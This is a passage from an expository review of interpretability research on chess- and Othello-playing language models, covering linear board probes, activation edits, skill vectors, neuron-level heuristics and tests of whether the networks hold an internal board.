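The failure of edits in one-layer networks is harder to interpret. Chiu and colleagues suggest that such a network may succeed by memorisation, without relying on the board. But they point out that in a one-layer network the probe can only go after the last layer, where the only remaining step is the matrix that turns the vector into scores. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, such as an opponent's disc next to the empty square and one's own disc behind it, and a matrix cannot compute such combinations. An edit there would fail even if the layer had just used a perfect representation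 of the board to choose its moves. A fairer test would change the board representation inside the layer, after the attention heads and before the MLP.

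## Chess-playing models: linear probes on a blog, then in a paper

Probes recovered the board much less accurately from the Othello network trained on human championship games than from the one trained on random games. In the blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Adam Karvonen called this a major caveat, because people rarely want a model to learn from random data. For example, sampling uniformly from all possible programs would not produce a training set of useful code.

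Karvonen, an independent researcher, suspected that the championship network had seen too few games, about 130,000 compared with 20 million. He tested the idea on chess because billions of human chess games are available online.

### Learning chess from game records

He prepared two datasets. One held 16 million human games from the public database of Lichess, an online chess site. The other held 5 million games that he generated by having Stockfish, a superhuman chess engine, play White at full strength against weaker and equal versions of itself.

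The networks read each game one character at a time in the standard PGN text format, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Toshniwal and colleagues had given their networks the starting and ending squares of every move, but PGN usually gives only the piece and its ending square. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3, so working out which square it left requires knowing where the knights were. Castling, written "O-O", moves two pieces without naming a square.

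Karvonen trained an 8-layer network with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer network with 50 million. Their residual streams are 512 numbers wide, as in Othello-GPT. After one day of training on four consumer graphics cards, the larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and played at a rating of about 1300 on Elo, the standard scale of chess strength. A version trained for a few more days reached about 1500. The Lichess games in the training data averaged about 1690. The networks' ratings are approximate because they depend on the strength of Stockfish's weakest setting when it has only a fraction of a second per move.

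The network was not replaying games from memory. In a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

These results fit the guess about data. The chess network made an illegal move about 0.2% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version of Othello-GPT. But the two experiments differ in game, notation and network size as well as number of games, so they can't show that 16 million human games of Othello would have solved the original problem.

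### Thirteen labels for each square

A chess square can be empty or hold one of six types of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possible states. For each square, Karvonen trained a linear probe of the same form as the Othello probes, with 13 directions instead of three.

He trained one set of probes only on positions with White to move and another only on positions with Black to move. In PGN, the full stop after a move number comes just before White's move, so the White probes read the activations at each full stop. The Black probes read them at the space between White's move and Black's reply. Because a "white pawn" is always "my pawn" when White is to move, these probes in effect use relative labels, as Nanda's odd and even probes did.

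Karvonen reported the accuracy of the probes in the post and again in a paper that he wrote in March, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024):

| Network | Training games | Squares correct, post (%) | Squares correct, paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | Lichess | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| 16 layers | Lichess | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| 16 layers | Stockfish | 99.2 | not included |
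| 8 layers, random weights | none | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| 16 layers, random weights | none | 70.6 | 74.7 |

The main text of the post gives only the 99.2% figure, for the network trained on engine games. The figures relevant to human games are 98.0% and 98.6%. The paper's figures are higher, but those for the random networks also rose by about 4 points, which suggests that the test had changed, perhaps through a different mix of positions.

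The random networks do well partly because chess boards are easy to guess. At least half the squares are always empty, and many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game. A later paper that Karvonen co-wrote, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), tested whether these squares inflated the scores by leaving out empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares. The probe's F₁ score, which accounts for both missed pieces and false detections, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

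Karvonen also trained a linear probe with ordinary colour labels on all moves together, and it got 86% of squares right. *Measuring Progress* describes such probes as unsuccessful, which is fair compared with 98% or more. But 86% is still well above the score for a random network, whereas the colour probes in Othello barely beat their baseline. A likely reason is that colour in chess depends heavily on location. A piece on the first rank is usually white regardless of whose turn it is, so a probe can guess its colour without that information.

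*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) trained another chess model, a 12-layer network, on 94 million Lichess games and probed it with white and black labels, without separating White's turns from Black's. The best probes got about 95% of squares right. Relative labels still seem to describe chess networks better, but the choice of labels matters much less than it did for Othello-GPT.

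Probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer network and at layer 12 in the 16-layer network. If the networks computed the board state as quickly as possible and then used the remaining layers to choose a move, accuracy should have peaked at about the same layer in both. Karvonen took the difference to mean that the deeper network does many computations in parallel.

### How many whole boards are right?

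Karvonen also published the post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, on LessWrong, where a commenter objected that "99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy" and asked whether he had checked whole positions.

A board has 64 squares. If the probe's errors were independent of each other, the share of boards with no error would be

0.992⁶⁴ ≈ 0.60

The errors may not be independent, but there is also a limit that holds in any case. At 99.2%, the probe gets 64 × 0.008 ≈ 0.51 squares wrong per board on average. Every wrong board has at least one wrong square, so at most 51% of boards can be wrong. The commenter's 50% is therefore almost exactly the worst case. The same calculation for Karvonen's other figures gives:

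| Squares correct (%) | Wrong squares per board | Whole boards correct if errors are independent (%) | Whole boards correct in the worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.0 | 1.28 | 27 | 0 |
| 98.6 | 0.90 | 41 | 10 |
| 99.1 | 0.58 | 56 | 42 |
| 99.2 | 0.51 | 60 | 49 |
| 99.6 | 0.26 | 77 | 74 |

For a given per-square accuracy, more boards are completely right if errors cluster. Clustering seems likely in chess, because a probe that misses a move gets two squares wrong, the one the piece left and the one it reached. If every wrong board had exactly two errors, 99.6% accuracy per square would mean that 87% of boards were completely right.

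No one seems to have published the whole-board accuracy of these probes, but *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) reports it for a system that reads chess positions from images. The system got 99.57% of squares and 76.61% of whole boards right, and the whole-board figure is close to the 75.9% predicted by the formula for independent errors. The formula can therefore be quite accurate, though a system that reads images makes different kinds of mistakes from a probe.

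Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks to output the full position after every move. Their measure is stricter than whole-board accuracy because a prediction must also get the side to move, castling rights and move counters right. On human games, their networks with roughly 17 to 43 million parameters got at least 99.85% of positions exactly right. On games of random legal moves cut to the same lengths, they got 92.5% to 99.0%. On complete random games, which run longer, the best network got only about 80%.

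A network about the size of Karvonen's can therefore track human games almost perfectly if its training directly rewards this. He trained his networks only to predict the next character, which gave less reward for tracking a piece that did not affect the coming moves.

It is also unclear how much the probe's errors matter. The 16-layer network made illegal moves about 0.2% of the time, while its probe probably misread at least one square on between a tenth and a quarter of boards. Either most of the errors concern squares that don't affect the chosen move, or the probe misreads positions that the network represents correctly. Still, the probe's 99.2% accuracy doesn't show that the network nearly always has a perfect board.

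### Estimating how strong the players are

Unlike random Othello games, human chess games reflect the players' skill, and a network that can estimate that skill should predict the next move better. The networks' training text did not include the players' ratings.

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's Elo rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, but a probe on a random network had an average error of only 215 points. Most players in the data had similar ratings, so even a poor estimate was not far off.

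He then had the probe distinguish players rated below about 1550 from players rated above about 2050. It classified 89% of players correctly on the trained network and 66% on a random one. In the paper, the figures for the 16-layer network are 90.5% and 69.3%. Training therefore made the players' strength easier to read, although a good deal of it was already available from the moves.

The skill probe was most accurate after the last layer, and the board probe in the middle or later layers. Karvonen suggested that the network computes the position and some candidate moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that this estimate helps it choose among those moves in the last layers.

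### Deleting a piece

In January he wrote that interventions would strengthen the evidence, but that he had run out of time. He published them on 20 March in a second post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, and the paper describes the same experiments.

Most changes to a chess position leave most legal moves legal, so changing a random piece would be a weak test. Karvonen therefore deleted the piece that the network was about to move:

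1. Give the network a partial game and find its most likely move, for example the white pawn from c2 to c3.
2. Remove that pawn from a copy of the board, which now serves as the answer key.
3. Take the probe's vector p for "my pawn" on c2 and subtract a multiple of it from the residual stream x at several layers, so that x′ = x − αp. The text of the game stays the same.
4. Draw five moves at random from the network's predicted probabilities, and count how many are legal on the altered board.

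Over 5,000 positions, the share of legal moves was:

| Network | Legal on the altered board (%) | Legal on the original board (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5 | 99.9 |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0 | 85.4 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0 | 99.8 |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4 | 81.8 |

Without an edit, the network often picks moves for the missing piece, so only about 41% of its moves are legal on the altered board. The edit raises this to 90% or more.

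Making moves from c2 less likely would be enough to keep most moves legal on the altered board, so the figures for the original board are the best evidence that the edit changes the board inside the network. For the edited 16-layer network, 92.0% of moves were legal on the altered board and 85.4% on the original one. So at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only with the piece gone, for example because a queen moved onto the square where the pawn had stood. For the 8-layer network the figure is at least 8.6%. An edit that only discouraged moving the pawn would not explain these moves.

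The edit was still crude. In heat maps of the probe's output, the c2 pawn disappeared, but the other white pawns also became less distinct. Karvonen tried several more complicated methods, including gradient descent on the activations, as in the 2022 Othello work, and none worked better than plain subtraction. When he tried a range of values of α for each position and kept any that worked, about 98% of moves were legal. That figure is an upper limit, because he chose α after seeing which values produced legal moves.

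He also edited the 8-layer network at one layer at a time:

| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

Editing the best single layer came within five points of editing several layers, so one layer was nearly enough here, unlike in the workshop paper on Othello. Editing the first layers did substantial damage, while editing the last one gave 42.5%, about the same as with no edit.

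*Exploring the Limits of Probes* repeated the deletion test on its own 12-layer network with almost 500,000 edits. The edits raised the total probability that the network gave to legal continuations on the altered board from 41% to 89%. The paper also included a control that Karvonen's experiments lacked, a random vector of the same length as the probe's. The random vector left the network's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit and not just its size. As in Othello-GPT, the layers where the probe was most accurate were not the best ones to edit. Probes did best at layers 7 and 8, while edits worked best between layers 3 and 7.

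Random vectors are a fairly easy control to pass. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studied absolute pins, in which a piece cannot move because it shields its king, in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer. A linear probe detected them well, and changing activations along the pin direction changed the network's evaluation of the position. But two controls, one of which used a placebo direction for a broader concept, made it less clear that the effect was specific to pins. Karvonen's deletion test is less open to this problem because it checks exactly which moves become legal.

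### The skill vector

Karvonen had noticed that his networks played badly from unusual positions. When he started the game with 20 random moves, the 16-layer network's win rate against Stockfish's weakest level fell from about 70% to 17%. He suggested that the network played weak moves because it predicts what the players will do next, and players who open with 20 random moves are probably weak. The drop might also mean that the network had learned only the surface patterns of normal games. The skill probe's results fit Karvonen's explanation, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

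To test this, he tried to raise the network's estimate of the players' skill. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, again between turns 25 and 35, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(strong) − mean(weak)

He then added a multiple of v to the residual stream at several layers and at every character, or subtracted it to make the network play worse. A similar vector from the skill probe worked almost as well. The win rates below count a draw as half a win and come from 5,000 games per setting:

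| Network | Starting position | No change (%) | Skill vector added (%) | Skill vector subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers | standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement in win rate of "up to 2.6 times". This figure applies only to the larger network after random openings, where its win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the same network gained 2.7 percentage points. Karvonen chose the settings that worked best for each case, which probably inflates the small gains somewhat but can't explain the large one. Even the large gain made up only about half of the drop in win rate caused by the random openings.

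A reader on LessWrong suggested that random openings might push any game towards an even result, whatever the players' strength. Karvonen tested this by playing Stockfish against itself at different levels. Again counting draws as half, level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal position and after 20 random moves. At higher levels, the stronger side did better after 20 random moves than from the normal position. So the drop for his networks was not a general effect of random openings. The stronger engine always played White in these tests, which might have helped it, and Karvonen said he was not sure what to make of the results.

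The experiment supports Karvonen's explanation that some of the network's ability was present but unused. Subtracting the vector is less informative, because many other changes to a network would also make it play worse. He checked that over 98% of the networks' moves were still legal, so they were not simply producing nonsense.

### From blog post to conference

The first post appeared on 3 January 2024, the second on 20 March, and the preprint of the paper within days of the second post. The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), which first met in 2024, accepted the paper, and Walker and Lyons cite the proceedings version. Karvonen added a note to the first post that mentioned the acceptance and told the average reader to read the posts instead of the paper.

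For the paper, Karvonen repeated some experiments with larger samples, including rating the networks on 1,000 games against Stockfish instead of 100. The paper credits the relative labels to the workshop paper by Nanda and colleagues, whereas the January post credits Nanda alone. Karvonen thanks Martin Wattenberg and Kenneth Li, who co-wrote the 2022 Othello paper, for feedback.

He had already corrected one error on the blog. The first version of a chart showed surprisingly many draws against the stronger levels of Stockfish, and he found that his code had counted every unfinished game as a draw. When he used Stockfish to judge the final positions, 77% of those games were wins for Stockfish. The mistake did not affect the estimated rating.

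### Later tests of chess models

Karvonen's work did not explain how a network computes the board from the text of a game. Mei proposed an algorithm for this computation in a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN games, in the 2025 workshop poster *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks on six datasets, two of which came from Karvonen's work. They tested the networks against an opponent that played legal moves as White and tried to provoke an illegal reply, rather than counting legal moves in typical games. The opponent's most effective strategy was to look one step ahead and choose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

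None of the networks passed. The ones trained on the largest datasets made legal moves in at least 99.75% of ordinary test positions, yet the attack forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. The standard network trained on 16 million Lichess games failed in nearly 40% of games, and in 86% when the games began with 30 random moves by each player. In general, more training data made the networks more robust, which fits Karvonen's guess about why the championship version of Othello-GPT did poorly.

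A high rate of legal moves is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model has learned the rules. A model whose moves are legal 99.8% of the time still has about a one in nine chance of making at least one illegal move in 60, and an opponent can look for the positions where it is most likely to make one.

Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that linear board probes had little causal connection to the moves of most of their networks. Choosing moves to confuse the probe was a poor way to provoke illegal moves. When the network trained on Lichess games made an illegal move under this attack, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the probe had the position right. Training a network together with a board probe also hardly improved the network.

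This result seems to contradict the deletion experiments because the two tests covered different layers. Balogh and Jelasity put their probes after the last layer, where Karvonen's edits had no effect either. By then the network has already used the board to choose its move, so a probe can accurately read a board state that no longer affects the move. Their probes also used colour labels for both players' turns. The result is good evidence against using a probe on the last layer to judge whether a network will move legally, but much weaker evidence about the middle layers.

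Karvonen's January post listed check among the rules that his 8-layer network had learned. However, PGN marks every check with a plus sign, so a network can learn to respond to the sign without working out from the board that the king is under attack. Yusuf ran a smaller test of this by deleting the plus signs, and described it in *Checking out models*, an informal write-up of a training-camp project. In positions with a check, the network's share of legal moves fell from 99.3% to 57.6%. After further training on 10,000 games without plus signs, it made legal moves 92.2% of the time without them.

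The drop shows that the network relied on the notation to detect check, which it could have worked out from the position. A probe that locates every piece correctly would not have revealed this. The drop does not show that the network's board was wrong, because a missing plus sign always meant no check in the training data, so deleting it gave the network false information as well as less information.

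## How the model computes the board, and the structure behind the probe directions

The linear probes showed how Othello-GPT represents the board, but not how it computes the board from a list of moves. They also left open whether the network relies on the whole board or only on the part that determines the next move, and whether the probe's 192 directions are related to one another.

### Many local rules

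In the forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for the computation in individual neurons. Their best guess is that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a few squares. The post is an interim report from a research training programme in which Nanda was a mentor.

The clearest example is neuron 421 of layer 1, counting from 0. It follows this rule:

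If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The player who has just moved to A4 is now the opponent. If that player already had a disc on D4 and the discs in between belonged to the other side, the move flips B4 and C4, and the whole line becomes "theirs". But the neuron detects that B4 and C4 are occupied, not who owned any of these discs, so its rule is a guess that is sometimes wrong. When B4 or C4 is "mine", the network takes more layers to reach the right answer.

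Lin and colleagues traced how the condition on B4 reaches neuron 421. Three attention heads in layer 0 pass on whether B4 comes before A4 in the move list. If it does, they suppress neuron 377 of that layer. Otherwise, neuron 377 becomes active and suppresses neuron 421.

They also applied a linear probe after every layer and tracked its output for individual squares. The probability of "theirs" often rose and fell several times in layers 0 to 4 before it settled, as one would expect if many unreliable rules add up. However, the probe came from layer 6, so some of the movement in the early layers may occur because the probe doesn't quite fit them.

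The evidence for the step from board to moves covers far more neurons. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 lines along which a move can be legal, each starting from the square played. Among neurons in layers 4 to 6 that respond to lines for a single move, they found detectors with F1 above 0.99 for 75.2% of the lines. With a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction on the neurons, the figure rose to 90.6%. The 1,036 lines seem to include 76 that start on the four centre squares, where nobody can play, so coverage of the playable lines may be higher.

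Neuron 1393 from Nanda's post is one such neuron. Switching these neurons off in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move by only 1.5% on average, while switching them off in layer 7 raised it by 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last layer lowers the probability of some legal moves because all legal moves are equally likely in the training games.

### Heuristics or an algorithm?

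The post's title suggests that the network never learned a proper method, but some readers doubted that a transformer of this size could do much better. Othello-GPT processes all the moves in parallel, so by the time the vector for move 20 contains a finished board, the vector for move 21 has gone through the same layers. One commenter explained that a part of the network that computed flips would need its own earlier results as input. Those results arrive too late, so the network has to use information that is only probably right.

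Another commenter questioned the contrast between a bag of local rules and an algorithm. A circuit can add two numbers correctly in a fixed number of steps, even though each gate performs only a trivial logical operation and nothing in the circuit looks like an algorithm. By analogy, a bag of local rules could be an algorithm running in parallel if a short description generates all the rules.

A succinct algorithm for Othello could apply one rule about lines to every square and direction. Lin and colleagues found that neuron 421's rule does not carry over to other positions on the board, which is some evidence that the model doesn't work this way. But they studied few such rules in detail, and they say they can't exclude a succinct algorithm that runs alongside the heuristics.

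These rules describe how the network computes the board, so they are compatible with it storing the board linearly. Linear storage also makes unreliable rules easier to combine. Every neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, so if five rules push B4 one unit towards "theirs" and two push it one unit back, the coordinate along that direction ends up at three. Later layers can read the total without information about which rules contributed.

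### Decision trees for neurons

Aditya Singh and four colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2024 post, automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each MLP neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from 320 features of the game, which covered the relative label of every square, which square the last move filled, and which discs that move flipped. The tree makes each prediction through a series of at most four yes-or-no tests on these features. The test results that lead to a high activation form a rule that people can read.

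In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They outperformed two simpler methods, a sparse linear model and a classic rule-learning program. The rest may do something less rule-like, but some may just need longer rules. For example, a line with three trapped discs involves five squares, one more than a tree with four questions can check.

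To test the trees, the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees' outputs. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy dropped sharply, especially for neurons in layers 5 and 6.

In a finer test, Singh and colleagues took each of the 60 playable squares and picked two lines that can make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees respond to one line, then compared positions where that line made the move legal with control positions where only the other line did.

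| Effect on the move | Line whose neurons were off | Control line |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability, all 60 squares | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability fell below 1% of its old value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| The same, for the 48 squares outside the middle 4 by 4 | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The abstract reports damage about 5 to 10 times stronger than in the controls. That fits the strict measures on the 48 outer squares, but the average drop in probability over all squares was less than twice that of the controls. Even in the best case, the move kept more than 1% of its original probability over 92% of the time. The trees pick out neurons that matter for a particular line, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the network support the same move. They also point to work on circuits that pass changes of ownership from move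 to move. These circuits aren't local rules, and their method would miss them.

### Is there a second copy of the board?

In the same paper, linear probe accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33% after the researchers removed the original probe's directions and trained a new probe. The drop is more impressive because they removed only two directions per square. Removing a probe's directions doesn't generally remove all linear information about a feature, since a new probe can use any other directions correlated with it.

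The researchers concluded that the board representation is unique. Their test rules out only a second copy that a linear probe can read with relative labels at that layer, so it would miss a copy encoded nonlinearly. Li and colleagues inferred too much from a failed linear probe in 2022, and the same caution applies here, although there is no evidence of a hidden copy.

### Other architectures, same board?

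Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard wanted evidence that did not depend on probes at all. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* they trained seven language models on the two datasets from 2022 and varied the number of games. The error rates below are for their GPT-2, trained from random weights on synthetic games:

| Training games | Illegal move when predicting one move (%) | Illegal move when generating two moves (%) |
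|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.2 | 76.3 |
| 20,000 | 26.8 | 70.8 |
| 200,000 | 13.6 | 43.6 |
| 2 million | 10.4 | 29.0 |
| full set | under 0.1 | 5.2 |

The other models followed a similar course. Models pretrained on ordinary text were often worse at Othello than models trained from scratch.

Yuan and Søgaard interpret the errors on two moves as a sign that models have difficulty planning ahead. This is a little puzzling, because one legal move leads to another ordinary position, where the model's error rate should again be under 0.1%.

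They compared what the models had learned using a technique for aligning the vocabularies of two languages. They learned a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to another's for the same games, then measured the cosine similarity after mapping. It ranged from 69% to 97% for the pairs in their main comparison. They concluded that the models had learned similar board features, and that this was stronger evidence for an internal board than either earlier Othello study had offered.

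That conclusion is too strong. The aligned models had seen only 20,000 games, and at that stage the seven models still predicted illegal moves on 24% to 38% of synthetic positions. Two models could also produce similar vectors because both encode recent moves or are about to predict the same squares. Without an intervention or a baseline to rule out these explanations, high similarity doesn't show that the shared content is a board. The learning data are more useful because they show that these architectures need far more than a few thousand games to learn the rules.

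### The whole board, or enough of it

In January 2023, gjm worried that the probes might just be working backwards from the legal moves. Two papers led by Keyon Vafa used behavioural tests to look for a related weakness.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had released. One test takes two openings that lead to the same board and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. Another takes two different boards and checks whether the network distinguishes the continuations that are legal on only one of them. A third replaces some of the network's moves with other legal ones and counts how many games stay legal to the end.

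| Network | Same board, same continuations | Different boards, precision | Different boards, recall | Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | Legal games, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

The synthetic network passes every test, which makes it hard to argue that it has only memorised typical sequences. The championship network fails badly, though its score of zero for equal boards may be too harsh. Two openings that reach the same board fail this test if any move in any of 30 continuations sampled after one opening gets less than 1% probability after the other. A network that has learned strategy gives low probabilities to bad but legal moves, so a slight difference in probability between the two openings could push such a move below 1%.

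The detour results are harder to dismiss. At a replacement rate of 1%, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one replaced move, and 34% of the championship network's games became illegal. So roughly three quarters of its games with a replaced move became illegal, usually after only one or two replacements.

The 2025 paper asks a different question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained five kinds of network on Othello, including a 12-layer transformer. In their appendix, the top prediction of every one was legal at least 99.2% of the time. The test then goes as follows:

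1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and pick 100 positions with their labels.
2. Train the network further on these 100 examples.
3. Look at its answers for other positions, and repeat with 100 different sets of labels.

The labels carry no meaning, so no output for a new position is more correct than another. But if the network generalises by board, it should give the same output for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and usually independent outputs for different boards. Each property has a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

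The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training had not given the model a tendency to generalise by board. Vafa and colleagues also split the pairs of different boards by whether they had the same legal next moves. The second score was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others. The network tended to treat different boards alike when they required the same prediction.

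They also trained networks to output the full board. For Mamba networks, an alternative to the transformer, the predicted board often contained mistakes but had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They write that the model recovers "enough of" the board to calculate the next moves.

This method avoids the 2022 labeling problem because it depends only on whether two boards are equal. It gives the same result whether the squares are labeled black and white or "mine" and "theirs".

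It is still weaker evidence against a full board than it first appears. The positions all came from the first ten moves of a game, so the result may not hold for fuller boards. And when Vafa and colleagues used larger amounts of real data about the board, the Othello training helped the transformer a great deal:

| Question about the position | Transformer from scratch (% correct) | Trained on Othello first (% correct) |
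|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| How are Black's discs split along the edges? | 96.7 | 99.6 |

A network that kept only the legal moves would have little to offer on the first question.

The networks also differ from the one that Nanda probed. In that network, Garg found that linear probes with relative labels recover nearly everything that flips add to the position, which is more than legal moves require. Both findings could hold if the middle layers represent the full board, while a network that learns from 100 examples mostly reuses what is prominent near its output, where the legal moves dominate. Running the 2025 test on Li and colleagues' network, with access to different layers, would help to check this explanation.

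### Square vectors, colour vectors and a binding matrix

Lee and colleagues used tensor product representations to find what the linear probe's 192 directions have in common. Paul Smolensky proposed these representations in 1990 as a way for a network to store structured information in a single vector.

The idea is to give each square s a vector rₛ and each label c a vector f_c. (Lee and colleagues call the labels "colours", although they are the relative ones.) To record that square s has label y(s), multiply every entry of rₛ by every entry of f_y(s). The result is a small table of numbers, the outer product. Adding up the tables for all squares gives the binding matrix:

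B = Σₛ rₛ f_y(s)ᵀ

To find the label of a square, multiply the matrix by that square's vector on one side and each label's vector on the other:

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

Substituting the sum for B shows why this works:

score(s, c) = Σₜ (rₛ · rₜ)(f_y(t) · f_c)

If the square vectors are all at right angles to each other, rₛ · rₜ is zero for every other square t, so only the label of s remains. If they are nearly at right angles, the other squares add a little noise.

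The probe doesn't receive B, so it learns a linear map M that computes the matrix from the network's activation vector h, B = M(h), together with the square and label vectors. With 52 numbers per square vector and 2 per label vector, its size is

64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 weights

or 57.5% of the linear probe's size, for the same accuracy of about 99%. Two numbers per label are enough for the same reason that two directions per square are.

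Lee and colleagues then used the structure to change the board. To turn a disc on square s from "theirs" to "mine", they computed the change in the binding matrix,

ΔB = rₛ (f_mine − f_theirs)ᵀ

converted it back to an activation vector with the pseudo-inverse of M (the closest thing to running M backwards), and added that vector at every layer for the latest move. On 1,000 test positions, the average error was close to zero, as it was for the linear probe's directions, and it stayed low when they changed several squares at once. They tried a range of strengths for each test position, which makes the numbers look somewhat better than a fixed strength would. This applies to both kinds of edit, so the comparison between them is fair.

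### Is the board still linear?

The structured probe is a linear probe with a constraint on its weights. Once training has fixed the square and label vectors, each score is a weighted sum of the 512 activations, and one can calculate the weights for every square and label. These weights had high cosine similarity with the directions of a separately trained linear probe.

The significance of this agreement depends on the size of the square vectors. With 64 numbers per vector, every square can have its own dimension, and the structured probe is just the linear probe written differently, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. With 56 numbers, the squares have to share dimensions, and the two sets of directions still agreed closely.

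To test whether any compression would do as well as the structured probe, they also approximated the linear probe's weights with a lower-rank matrix, which has fewer parameters. This approximation reached only 85% accuracy at the same size as the structured probe, and needed 1.5 times that size to reach 99%. The comparison slightly favours the structured probe, because they trained it under its constraints but compressed the linear probe after training. Training a linear probe at low rank from the start would be a fairer test.

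The geometry is more persuasive. For each square, they looked up the squares with the most similar vectors. About 60% were neighbours on the board, and most of the others lay on the same row, column or diagonal. The distance in rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. To see how much of this the method produces by itself, they trained the probe on artificial activations, with a random vector for every pair of square and label. Distance then explained 24% of the variance, and it explained 3% for a probe trained on boards with random discs. Othello-GPT's activations therefore contain some of the board's layout, beyond what the probe or the games impose.

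The claim that the model represents the board linearly is therefore true but incomplete, because the probe directions are related to one another. The probe reads the whole board from the 104 entries of the binding matrix, whereas two independent directions per square would require 128 numbers.

Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate places for squares and labels, and don't connect the structure to the neurons or heads that write the board. This kind of probe also requires the researcher to guess the structure beforehand, which is easy for a game board but much harder for ordinary text.

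### When a move breaks the rules

Most Othello studies probe individual positions. *From States to Dynamics* (David Cao, Sai Sumedh Hindupur and Demba Ba, November 2026) examines whether the activations also reflect the rules that govern how positions change.

It repeats the comparison of probes on a larger set of 1.16 million positions, and obtains 99.20% for the structured probe and 99.37% for the linear one. It then applies the structured probe to 1,000 moves that each flip exactly one disc, and compares each with another legal move in the same position that leaves that disc alone. The gap between the probe's scores for "mine" and "theirs" on that square changed by about 14 between the two moves. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, so this is a very large change in the odds, and the probe can clearly detect a single flip from the activations.

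The researchers sorted illegal moves into three classes: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that capture nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. They replaced one move in a real game with a move from one of these classes to get pairs of sequences that differ in a single token.

A linear probe after layer 5 distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy (chance is 50%). A probe that also classified the moves was 78% accurate (chance is 25%). It did worst on moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because occupancy is the easiest part of the board to compute.

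They also tried to detect illegal moves without any labelled examples. Their method measures how far the activation vector travels from one move to the next,

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

and compares this with the usual distance at that point in legal games. After an illegal move the steps tend to be shorter than usual. A randomly chosen illegal move got a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen legal one 68% of the time. This rose to about 75% when the researchers first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

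Neither figure is good enough for a practical detector. At the threshold they chose for the raw activations, 37% of legal control moves also triggered the detector. The result is also a correlation, and they left to later work the question of whether pushing the activations towards a rule violation would change what the network plays.

### Where the linear representation hypothesis stands

Nanda presented his result as moderate evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis has since split into versions that should be judged separately. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some of them this way.

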